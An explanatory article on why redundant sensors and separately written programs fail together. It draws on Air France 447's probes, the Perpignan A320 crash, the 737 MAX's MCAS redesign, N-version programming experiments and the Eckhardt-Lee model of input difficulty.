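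The probes also shared a specification. The certification rules required tests in supercooled water, which is liquid below its freezing point, at altitudes up to 30,000 feet and temperatures down to −40 °C, but did not cover ice crystals. The 13 events occurred between 34,000 and 39,000 feet, 12 of them in air colder than −40 °C. Airbus had required additional tests since 1995, including some with ice crystals, and all three probe models certified on the A330 from 1996 to 2007 passed them. But no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition found in flight, and scientists did not know precisely the size and density of the crystals at those altitudes. Three probes from different manufacturers would still have relied on the same tests.

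French regulators had ordered the replacement of an earlier Goodrich probe in 2001, after similar losses of airspeed readings. In 2007, Airbus recommended a newer Thales model, the C16195BA, but did not require it. Air France decided in April 2009 to fit that model to its whole A330 and A340 fleet. The first aircraft received its new probes on 30 May, two days before the accident, but the aircraft lost on flight 447 still had the old ones.

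After the accident, European regulators banned the C16195AA from these aircraft and required Goodrich probes in at least two of the three positions. The change removed a vulnerable model and allowed some diversity, since an airline could keep one newer Thales probe. Different models may clog at different crystal concentrations, so a cloud that blocks one may leave the others working. A dense enough cloud could still block all three.

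### Two frozen sensors outvote a good one

On flight 447, the probes clogged and cleared at slightly different times, and the computers noticed. Near Perpignan, two faulty sensors agreed.

The aircraft was an A320 on a flight to check its systems at the end of a lease. According to FlightGlobal, a maintenance company had rinsed it with water three days earlier without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that water entered at least two of the three sensors and later froze. BEA's *Information Sheet I* reports that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at 32,000 feet. They stayed in the same positions until the end of the flight.

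Two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same reading because they were measuring nearly the same airflow in steady cruise. A passage about the accident, reproduced on a pilots' forum, describes them as blocked "at identical values" (RegDep, ChristiaanJ and Huck, 2010). The crew later slowed the aircraft to test its stall protection. The true angle of attack rose, but the two frozen readings did not change. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and the protection did not act. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

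Suppose the two sensors froze at 4 degrees and the true angle later reached 14. The voter would receive 4, 4 and 14, the same numbers it would receive if the true angle were 4 degrees and the third sensor were stuck at 14. A rule that uses only these numbers must give the same answer in both situations, so it must be wrong in one of them. Changing the threshold or replacing the middle value with another formula does not help.

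Majority voting is sensible only when sensors fail independently. Rinsing all the sensors with water removes that independence because they can then freeze together, and the voter receives no information about maintenance. Extra sensors of the same type, rinsed the same way, could have frozen too.

Comparing sensors with each other misses the information in how each reading changes over time. An angle-of-attack sensor should move as an aircraft descends and slows down, so two sensors that stay perfectly still are suspect even if they agree.

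Designers can also use a different rule when missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The A330's stall warning uses the highest valid angle of attack instead of the middle one. One good sensor can therefore trigger the warning even if the other two are frozen at low values, unless the computers have already rejected the good one. But one sensor stuck at a high value can also set off a false warning.

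### One vane per flight on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of its nose. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software that moves the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down at high angles of attack. Boeing added it because the MAX's engines, which are larger and further forward than on earlier 737s, made it too easy to raise the nose further as the aircraft approached a stall.

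In the original design, one of two flight control computers ran MCAS on each flight and read only the vane on its own side. The computers normally alternated between flights. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down, and because the false reading persisted, it could do so again each time the pilots trimmed the aircraft back. A false reading from the left vane had the same effect on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

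Boeing could use one vane because it had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" condition, assuming that pilots would notice the movement and counter it within seconds. The rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, which are two classes higher. Certification guidance allows a major condition about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a single vane was reliable enough to meet that limit.

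Boeing considered MCAS too much in isolation when it classified the failure condition. A vane that keeps giving wrong readings can trigger MCAS repeatedly. The vane also supplies other systems, so its failure can cause a false stall warning and incorrect airspeed and altitude displays at the same time. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, the design would have been unacceptable no matter how reliable the vane was.

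Airbus had also classified the sudden loss of several airspeed readings as major, relying on crews' training in a procedure for it. Both manufacturers decided how much protection the equipment needed based on an assumption about how pilots would respond.

### What two vanes can do

If one vane reads 3 degrees and the other 24, at least one is wrong, but a computer cannot tell which from the two readings alone. If it uses the higher reading, it may push the nose down without cause. If it uses the lower one, it may fail to respond to a real stall. The average, 13.5 degrees, is wrong whichever vane is correct.

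The redesigned software, which regulators approved in 2020, therefore compares the vanes' readings and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also allows only one activation for each rise in the angle of attack, and limits the stabiliser's movement so that pilots can still control the aircraft by pulling on the column.

This is a 2-out-of-2 arrangement. If each vane fails once in 100,000 hours, a failure of either disables MCAS about once in 50,000 hours, twice as often as with one vane. But a false activation now requires both vanes to read wrongly high by a similar amount. This is a good trade-off because the aircraft can complete its flight without MCAS, which is needed only near a stall.

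Disabling MCAS still leaves the pilots with two conflicting sets of instruments. Boeing acknowledges in *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) that pilots with an angle-of-attack problem have had to work through an extensive checklist. A third source of angle-of-attack data could show which vane to ignore. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing 737-10 Safety Changes Unveiled As Flight Tests Ramp Up*, the European Union's regulator made developing such a "synthetic" source a condition for letting the MAX return to service.

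Boeing describes the resulting system as monitors that test each vane, not as a third reading that votes with the other two. The five monitors check whether a vane behaves as the laws of physics require. At take-off, it should briefly turn to a high angle as the nose rises. Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, it should read near zero. A vane hit by a bird may swing to a very high angle and lose its heating current, a combination that a real stall would not produce. If a vane fails a test, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see an "AOA FAIL" message showing whether the left or the right vane is at fault.

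The monitors can therefore identify which vane has failed, which comparing two vanes cannot do. They can also reject both vanes, because they check each one without relying on the other. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation for vane failures, and they concluded that the new monitors would have caught every one. This is good evidence that the monitors catch the kinds of failure that have already occurred on 737s, but weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind. The search also does not measure how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane. None of the three checks that Boeing describes is obviously suited to detecting two vanes that freeze in cruise, as the sensors did near Perpignan.

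Boeing also added a switch that turns off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Canada's regulator had demanded the switch because a persistent false warning makes the aircraft harder to fly safely. Boeing's engineers describe it as a back-up in case a fault gets past the monitors.

### Certification and retrofit

The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the first model with the new system, in October 2026. Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that this approval started the deadlines for the rest of the fleet. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains the law that set them. From October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX without a synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings, or their equivalents.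 From October 2029, no MAX may operate without them. Boeing must pay for the retrofit, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*.

The same deadlines apply to the smaller MAX 7, which the FAA (2026) approved in August with updated flight-control software and crew alerts. In early December, Canadian and European validation of the MAX 10 was still in its final stages, and Canada expected to finish in early 2027, according to Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*. Existing aircraft can thus fly for up to three more years with software that detects a disagreement between the vanes but does not identify the faulty one.

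### Calculating the angle of attack

Computers can estimate the angle of attack without a vane. When the wings are level, the angle of attack is approximately the aircraft's pitch angle minus its climb angle. If an aircraft climbs at 10 metres per second with a true airspeed of 237 metres per second (461 knots), its climb angle is 10 ÷ 237 radians, or 2.4 degrees. If its nose points 4.5 degrees above the horizon, its angle of attack is about 2.1 degrees.

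Gyroscopes and accelerometers inside the aircraft can supply the pitch angle and the rate of climb, so a bird strike or ice on a vane does not affect them. In turbulence, an angle of attack estimated from these values is less accurate than the reading from a healthy vane. An updraft of 5 metres per second adds 1.2 degrees to the true angle, which a calculation based on still air leaves out.

That accuracy is enough to identify the correct vane when two disagree. If one vane is correct, the estimate will be closer to it than to the faulty vane as long as the estimate's error is less than half the gap between them. With a gap of 5.5 degrees, the error must be less than 2.75 degrees. Near Perpignan, the same calculation could have indicated that the one good sensor was right and the two frozen ones were wrong.

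### Calculating the airspeed

The reverse calculation lets the computers work out the airspeed from the weight, altitude and angle of attack. In steady level flight, lift equals weight, and lift depends on the air density, the square of the speed and the angle of attack. Airbus has offered a back-up speed display based on this principle.

The method is much more precise at low speed. On the A330, a one-degree error in the measured angle of attack changes the calculated airspeed by about 5 knots during take-off or approach, but by 25 knots in cruise. Even the cruise error is far smaller than that of a blocked probe showing 97 knots instead of 272. On flight 447, the angle-of-attack sensors kept working while the pitot probes were blocked, so the angle-of-attack data was available.

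The aircraft's inertial units, which measure speed over the ground, provide another estimate. In the example of the blocked probe, the ground speed was 431 knots. The air data computers compared this with the false airspeed and calculated a tailwind of 249 knots, moments after a headwind of 30 knots. A computer could reject such an impossible change, keep the last credible wind and add 30 to 431 to recover the true airspeed of 461 knots. The estimate becomes less accurate as the real wind changes, but it could be used during a blockage of a minute or two.

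Each of these estimates depends on other measurements. If the angle-of-attack calculation uses the blocked probe's true airspeed of 182 knots, it gives a climb angle of 6.1 degrees and an angle of attack of −1.6 degrees instead of 2.1. An airspeed calculated from a frozen angle-of-attack sensor is also wrong. If the two measurements back each other up, ice on both the probes and the vanes can make both unusable. The inertial estimate is therefore valuable as a third method, because it needs neither measurement once it has a recent wind estimate.

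### Flying without the measurement

Sometimes the best response to a missing value is to do without it. This was relatively easy for MCAS. An aircraft's computers can also sometimes do without measured airspeed, because a large aircraft that keeps its pitch and thrust steady changes speed slowly. In the 13 earlier events that investigators studied, the longest continuous loss of valid airspeed was 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and every aircraft stayed within its normal flight limits.

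When the A330's computers lost valid airspeed data, they disconnected the autopilot and removed the protection against excessive angles of attack. There was a case for this, because the computers could not determine how long the blockage would last and the safe angle depends on the Mach number. A cautious alternative would be to keep using the lower stall-warning threshold that applies at high Mach numbers. On flight 447, this would have prevented the threshold from jumping to 10 degrees, but it would cause more false warnings if the aircraft really had slowed down.

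Such a fallback can start only after the system has identified the measurement as unreliable. Near Perpignan, two sensors agreed and the computers had rejected the only one that differed, so nothing indicated that a fallback was needed.

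## Do separately written programs fail separately?

Copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so an obvious defence against software faults is to run programs that different people have written. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The versions run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority result. Chen and Avižienis described the method in 1978 as a software counterpart to triplicated hardware.

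The "fundamental conjecture" of the method, according to Avižienis, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, is that programmers who work independently will seldom leave faults that cause similar errors at the same point in two versions. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson point out that nobody could test this, because he did not say how seldom. Some engineers relied on a stronger assumption that can be tested, which is that the versions fail statistically independently. If it holds, the formula for triplication applies to programs as well as to hardware.

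Supporters also hoped to save money. Avižienis suggested that combining versions that had skipped the usual verification might both cut costs and raise reliability. Others proposed running two versions on huge numbers of test inputs and accepting any answer on which they agreed, so that nobody would have to work out the right answers separately. Someone also suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

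Early experiments could not show whether the conjecture was true. Two of them took agreement between versions as proof of correctness, so a shared mistake would have gone unnoticed. In another, Kelly and Avižienis tested 18 programs on 100 inputs. On average, single programs failed on 27% of the inputs and groups of three failed on 20%. Programs that unreliable gain little from voting even if they fail independently, since the formula for triplication then gives a failure rate of about 18%.

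### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor.

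Knight and Leveson used the same problem as an earlier experiment, but rewrote the specification to remove the ambiguities that experiment had exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions by email. Each student received 15 sets of inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set of 200, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

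Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. For each input, a program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results, and a single wrong result counted as a failure. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, so if such events occur every ten minutes, a million inputs correspond to about twenty years of operation.

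Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

### Ten times too many joint failures

Independent programs sometimes fail on the same input by chance, so Knight and Leveson had to work out how often to expect it. If *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ are the programs' failure rates, the probability that none fails on a given input is

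*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)]

The remainder, 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, is the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input. At the observed failure rates, this would be about 126 inputs in a million, but the actual number was 1,255.

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs expected with independent failures | Inputs observed |
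|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 | about 126 | 551 |
| Exactly 3 | about 0.5 | 343 |
| 4 or more | about 0.001 | 361 |

On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

To judge whether chance could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson divided it by the standard deviation of the expected count, about 11, and got 100.51. By chance alone, this statistic would exceed 2.33 in only one experiment in a hundred, so they rejected independence "at the 99% confidence level", though the evidence was far stronger than that level requires.

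Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than the total suggests. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared none of those failures, or perhaps one. Other pairs failed almost independently. Program 22, the least reliable, failed together with program 6 on 15 inputs, compared with about 11 expected by chance.

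### What the shared mistakes were

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

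Programs that contain the same mistake do not necessarily fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles. This works in exact mathematics, but angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians have cosines of 0.9999995 and 0.9999980, which a computer that keeps five decimal places treats as equal. This fault made each of the four programs fail on between 71 and 206 inputs, but it made two or more of them fail together only eight times.

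Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some apparently different mistakes made programs fail together. The mistakes could be in unrelated parts of the programs, but certain inputs caused difficulty in all those parts. They described this with a formal model, one of several in which some inputs are harder than others for everybody. They concluded that small changes in how the programmers worked would make little difference.

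### The dispute

Avižienis and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years, and Knight and Leveson eventually answered them point by point.

The critics mainly objected that the students had followed no disciplined process, so the results measured only "their casual programming process". Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Sloppy work therefore does not explain the joint failures. A stricter process might still remove shared faults faster than individual ones, but showing this would require a controlled comparison of two processes on the same problem, which the critics had not made.

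They had their own experiment, in which six teams at UCLA wrote a flight control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair. Later tests uncovered five more faults, including another identical pair. Knight and Leveson objected that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not reported how often the versions failed together. The cosine mistake shows how much the two counts can differ. The numbers are also too small to settle much, although they are weak evidence that shared faults are more likely than others to survive testing.

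The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the missile problem, and the critics argued that a larger problem leaves more room for diversity. Knight and Leveson drew the opposite conclusion, because much of the extra length prescribed algorithms, variables and intermediate results, which left the teams less freedom to differ. The UCLA researchers had admitted that they overspecified part of the program.

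Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failed versions agree. If two of three versions fail differently, the voter finds no majority and can raise an alarm. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which produces no output has failed too. Which side is right depends on the application. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps, and the system can disconnect when they disagree because the crew can land without it. A system that must keep producing commands cannot disconnect.

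Nearly all these experiments share the weakness of using students. Professionals might make fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to expect their mistakes to be more varied. One participant with over ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a student with none.

Avižienis also argued that Knight and Leveson's study should not be called an "experiment" because nobody could repeat the procedure. But Knight and Leveson had published the specification and the method. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used that specification to repeat the study with AI coding agents, as Shape of Code describes in *reliability via n version programming* (2026).

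### The same navigation program, 17 years apart

Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the single problem they used might be unusual. NASA sponsored a second large experiment in 1985. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* reports that 20 two-person teams at four American universities each wrote a program for an aircraft's navigation system. The program calculates acceleration from eight sensors and must recognise sensors that fail. Eckhardt and colleagues, including Kelly, one of the critics, reported the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). In more than 900,000 tests, between two and eight versions sometimes failed on the same input, and the analysis again rejected the assumption that the versions fail independently.

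*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports a 2002 experiment in which 34 teams of four undergraduates in Hong Kong programmed the same problem, using C instead of Pascal and a corrected specification. Of the 34 accepted programs, 30 passed all 100,000 random tests. The other four failed on 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 inputs. Two programs failed on the same input 57 times, and no input caused three to fail.

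Cai and colleagues present this as support for N-version programming, and the small number of joint failures does look encouraging. Knight and Leveson's calculation, applied to the four failure counts, predicts about 62 joint failures, so the total is what independence would give. But it hides differences between the pairs:

| Failures of the two versions | Joint failures expected by chance | Joint failures observed |
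|---|---|---|
| 618 and 1,351 | 8 | 25 |
| 2,760 and 1,351 | 37 | 32 |
| 618 and 2,760 | 17 | 0 |

The first pair failed together three times as often as chance predicts, while the last pair never failed together. One program in the last pair failed only in exceptional situations, when several sensors were out of action, and the other failed mostly in ordinary ones. Four faulty programs are too few to show which pattern is typical, and all 57 joint failures involved the same program, a poor one whose programmers had hard-coded intermediate results to suit a particular test.

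The paper's estimate that voting among three versions improves reliability 900 to 20,000 times is too high. It rests partly on dividing the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible trios, as if each pair of programs belonged to only one trio. Each pair belongs to 32. With that correction, the average trio fails about once in 330,000 inputs and the average single program once in 720, which is still a large improvement of roughly 460 times.

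The Hong Kong programs failed about a quarter as often as the NASA programs. Cai and colleagues give the NASA versions a failure rate of 6.9%, which would make the difference 50-fold. But they also mention almost 100,000 failures among those 20 versions, each run on 920,746 tests, which is a rate of about 0.5%. Knight and Leveson give a similar figure, 0.6%.

Teams in Hong Kong repeated some of the NASA teams' mistakes 17 years later, in another programming language. Eleven NASA teams and four in Hong Kong forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits. The most common mistake in Hong Kong, made by 13 of the 34 teams, was in the display module, the easiest part of the program. The specification described this module clearly, and Cai and colleagues suspect that the programmers paid it little attention. Shared faults evidently come from carelessness about easy parts as well as from difficult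 ones. Testing before acceptance found these mistakes.

The specification can also cause shared faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 61 distinct faults in a set of 20 programs. Fewer than 12% of them were correlated, but some affected as many as 14 programs. Most of the shared faults were trivial and easy to find by testing. Only two were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification caused both.

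### Three ordinary programs or one good one

Separately written versions of a program can be useful even if they don't fail independently. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that diverse channels are "significantly superior" to the best single programs, especially where failure is expensive. He accepted that versions tend to fail together, but argued that three programs of ordinary quality are still better than one program that receives all the effort.

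Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this against the earlier experiments. Knight and Leveson's average program failed on 698 inputs in a million, while the average group of three, using voting, failed on 37, a 19-fold reduction. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one input in a million. Shared faults therefore removed most of the theoretical gain, but the remaining improvement was still worthwhile.

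It is less clear whether spending the same money on a single program would have made the system more reliable. Eight of the 27 programs failed less often than the average voting trio, and six of those eight never failed. A developer who could identify those eight in advance would not need voting, but all 27 had passed their acceptance tests, and the programmers mostly underestimated their programs' reliability.

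Hatton's case also depends on voting helping more as programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues imitated better programming by removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs one at a time. The gain from voting fell from 19 times to 7 after four removals, then rose to 47 after nine. In the NASA data, the gain was smaller when single versions failed less often. Under conditions in which a single version failed 38 times in a million, the trio failed 18 times, a gain of only two. Where a single version failed 6,387 times in a million, the gain was 64.

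Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment set out to answer this question. Their modelling showed that dependence between versions can increase or decrease as the programs improve, and they concluded that nobody can assume diversity will always be more cost-effective.

A more modest argument for diversity does not need a figure for the average gain. Software projects vary a great deal, and a manager cannot know at the start whether a team will produce a good program or a bad one. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini compare a second version to insurance against an unusually unreliable first one. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues develop this idea in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*. The argument fits the experimental results well, since in each experiment a few bad programs caused most of the failures.

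Separate versions can also weaken protection against errors in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against them for the 777 because they would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against such errors.

Service experience adds little evidence on whether separately written programs fail separately. By 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure due to a software design fault in a system with diverse software, although Airbus aircraft and several railways used such systems. But the individual programs are usually very reliable, so such failures might have been rare even without diversity. When two versions did disagree in service, the cause could have been a temporary hardware fault, which identical copies would have tolerated just as well.

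### When correct programs disagree

Separately written programs can cause a voter to fail even if none of them contains a mistake. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) shows that versions that compare the results of finite-precision arithmetic cannot be guaranteed to reach the same decision.

Suppose a specification requires an action if the sum of three measurements exceeds 0.6, and the measurements are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, a program that adds 0.1 and 0.2 first gets 0.6000000000000001 and acts, while one that adds 0.2 and 0.3 first gets 0.6 and does nothing. The totals differ because the computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Both programs follow the specification and received identical inputs, unlike the flight computers that disagree because they read their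 sensors at different moments.

When three versions each compare a sum with a limit and the sum is very close to it, at least two still agree, and either result is acceptable. The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* shows how a second comparison can remove this majority. For example, version C's sum may be just above the first limit while those of versions A and B are just below it. C then takes one branch, and A and B take the other, where they must compare a new value with a second limit. If their values fall on opposite sides of that limit, the three versions produce three different outputs. Each output is acceptable, but the voter cannot choose one because there is no majority.

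Rounding the values first does not help, because 2.4999 and 2.5001 round to 2 and 3. Treating values within 0.01 of the limit as equal to it does not help either, because this only creates a new boundary 0.01 away. No rule that each version applies on its own can work. Such a rule would have to turn any two neighbouring values into the same number, so 1 would give the same result as 2, 2 the same result as 3, and so on along the whole scale. Every value would then give the same result, which would make the comparison meaningless.

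The versions could instead exchange their values and agree on one before each comparison. To do this, they must all calculate the same intermediate quantities, which requires the detailed specification that Knight and Leveson criticised at UCLA. Brilliant and colleagues proposed that each version should warn the voter when a value was close to a limit, so the voter could ignore its output. This leaves fewer versions to vote, and possibly none.

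How long the disagreement lasts depends on what data the programs keep from earlier calculations. If they calculate each output only from the latest inputs, the values soon move away from the limit and the versions agree again. A flight mode that depends on height also corrects itself, as long as each version keeps checking the height. But if one version has permanently rejected a sensor and the others have not, they may never agree again, and the only practical option is to switch to a backup or a safe state, whereas a single program would have kept running. The added risk may be small, but it varies with the application and there is no general way to estimate it.

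## Why do independent teams fail on the same inputs?

Knight and Leveson's programmers did not discuss their work with each other, yet their programs failed together ten times as often as expected by chance. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that if some inputs are harder to handle than others, separately written programs tend to fail on the same ones, even if the teams never communicate.

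### The difficulty of an input

Suppose a large number of teams each write a program from the same specification. The difficulty of an input is the share of those programs that fail on it, which is also the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. (Eckhardt and Lee called this the "intensity", and later writers changed the name.) If a tenth of the programs fail on an input, its difficulty is 0.1.

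Let θ(*x*) be the difficulty of input *x*. Eckhardt and Lee treat each team's program as a separate random draw from all the programs that could result, so one team's program gives no information about another's. On any particular input, two versions therefore do fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(*x*)². In operation, nobody knows which input will come next. The chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(*x*)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

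*P*(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so this is the same as

*P*(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

An input's difficulty, θ, is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. The average version's failure rate is E[θ], so if two versions failed independently, their joint failure rate would be (E[θ])². The actual joint failure rate is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications, because typically most inputs cause no version to fail and a few cause some versions to fail.

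Two identical coins can illustrate why programs that don't affect each other still tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and both coins are always tossed under the same condition. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on one is a sign that the condition favours tails, as a failure of one program is a sign that the input is hard.

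Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies to hardware, with physical stress in place of input difficulty. The three pitot probes on Air France 447 had separate heaters, but the cloud the aircraft flew through made a blockage more likely in all of them at once.

### One hard input in a hundred

Suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of zero. The average version fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs, or 1 in 1,000. If versions failed independently, two would fail together on 0.001² of inputs, or 1 in a million. Under the model, two fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, or 1 in 10,000.

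The pair is ten times as reliable as a single version, not a thousand times. If one version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other version fails with probability 1 in 10.

For a 2-out-of-3 vote, the formula for triplication still applies to each hard input separately. With *q* = 0.1, the majority fails with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³ = 0.028. Since 1% of inputs are hard, the system fails on 0.00028 of all inputs, or 280 in a million. If the versions failed independently across all inputs, it would fail on about 3 in a million. Voting therefore reduces the failure rate of a single version by a factor of less than four.

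Like Knight and Leveson's count, these figures include every input on which at least two versions are wrong, whether or not the wrong outputs agree.

In every row of the table below, the average version fails on 1,000 inputs in a million. Only the concentration of the failures changes.

| Difficulty of the hard inputs | Share of inputs that are hard | Joint failures of two versions, per million | Majority failures of three versions, per million |
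|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 10 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 100 | 280 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.17% | 600 | 1,080 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the difficulty is 1, every version fails on the same inputs, so developing versions separately is no better than copying one. If the difficulty is 0.6, voting makes failure more likely, as it does with hardware channels that are more likely to fail than to work. These effects can't be seen in the average failure rate, which is 1 in 1,000 in every case.

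Adding versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than 10% of possible versions to fail. Majority voting among five versions cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would cut it by a factor of more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough under independence. If some inputs cause more than half of possible versions to fail, adding versions makes a wrong majority on those inputs more likely. In another of their examples, the system was most reliable with seven versions.

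### Difficulty in a programming contest

Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their difficulty figures because nobody had enough programs to measure them. Two decades later, van der Meulen's *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008) used programs from the Online Judge, a contest website that had collected over 2.5 million programs for more than 1,500 problems. The programmers lived all over the world, so being taught together does not explain their shared mistakes.

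One of these problems, called "3n+1", gives the program two numbers and asks about all the whole numbers between them. In some inputs the larger number comes first. About 26% of the programs van der Meulen analysed (3,585) did not swap the numbers and answered 0. Every input in reverse order therefore had a difficulty of at least 0.26, and two programs chosen at random would both fail on it at least 7% of the time.

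Across the problems, unreliable programs failed almost independently, but failures became more correlated as programs became more reliable. The model can account for this. If all hard inputs are equally difficult and make up a share *s* of the total, joint failures are 1/*s* times as common as independence predicts. Debugging tends to remove the mistakes that affect many inputs first, so the remaining failures fall on fewer inputs and *s* shrinks. Pairs of reliable programs still failed only about a hundredth as often as single ones on average, a far better result than in the worked example. But the programs were only tens to hundreds of lines long, and van der Meulen does not extend the conclusions to larger ones.

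### Making the teams work differently

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different development methods. A manager might force diversity by giving each team its own programming language or test procedure. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ(A) or θ(B), and the variance becomes a covariance:

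*P*(both fail) = E[θ(A)] × E[θ(B)] + Cov(θ(A), θ(B))

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under method A also tend to be hard under method B. It is negative if the inputs that are hard under A tend to be easier than average under B, in which case the pair fails together less often than independence predicts.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose methods A and B each have a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. If the same 1% is hard for both, two versions, one from each method, fail together on 100 inputs in a million. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, they fail together on 50. The figure falls to 1, as it would if the versions failed independently, only when 1% of A's hard inputs are hard for B, the same proportion as among all inputs. The versions do better than independence only if A's hard inputs are less likely than inputs in general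 to be hard for B.

There are few observations of this. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately inserted faults. Littlewood and colleagues call the second experiment "rather a contrived" case.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a clearer mechanism by which programs can avoid failing together. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. A follow-up study switched individual faults in early versions on and off and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs never did, because one program's fault could only produce a false 1 and the other's could only produce a false 0. The first fault could cause a failure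 only when the correct answer was 0, and the second only when it was 1, so they could not cause failures on the same input. However, this result concerns pairs of faults rather than whole programs, and nobody had planned it.

Forced diversity can be worthwhile even without a negative covariance. Since (θ(A) − θ(B))² is never negative, θ(A)θ(B) is at most the average of θ(A)² and θ(B)². A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. This favours mixing when a manager cannot tell which method is better. But if B is much worse than A, an AA pair can still be the best choice.

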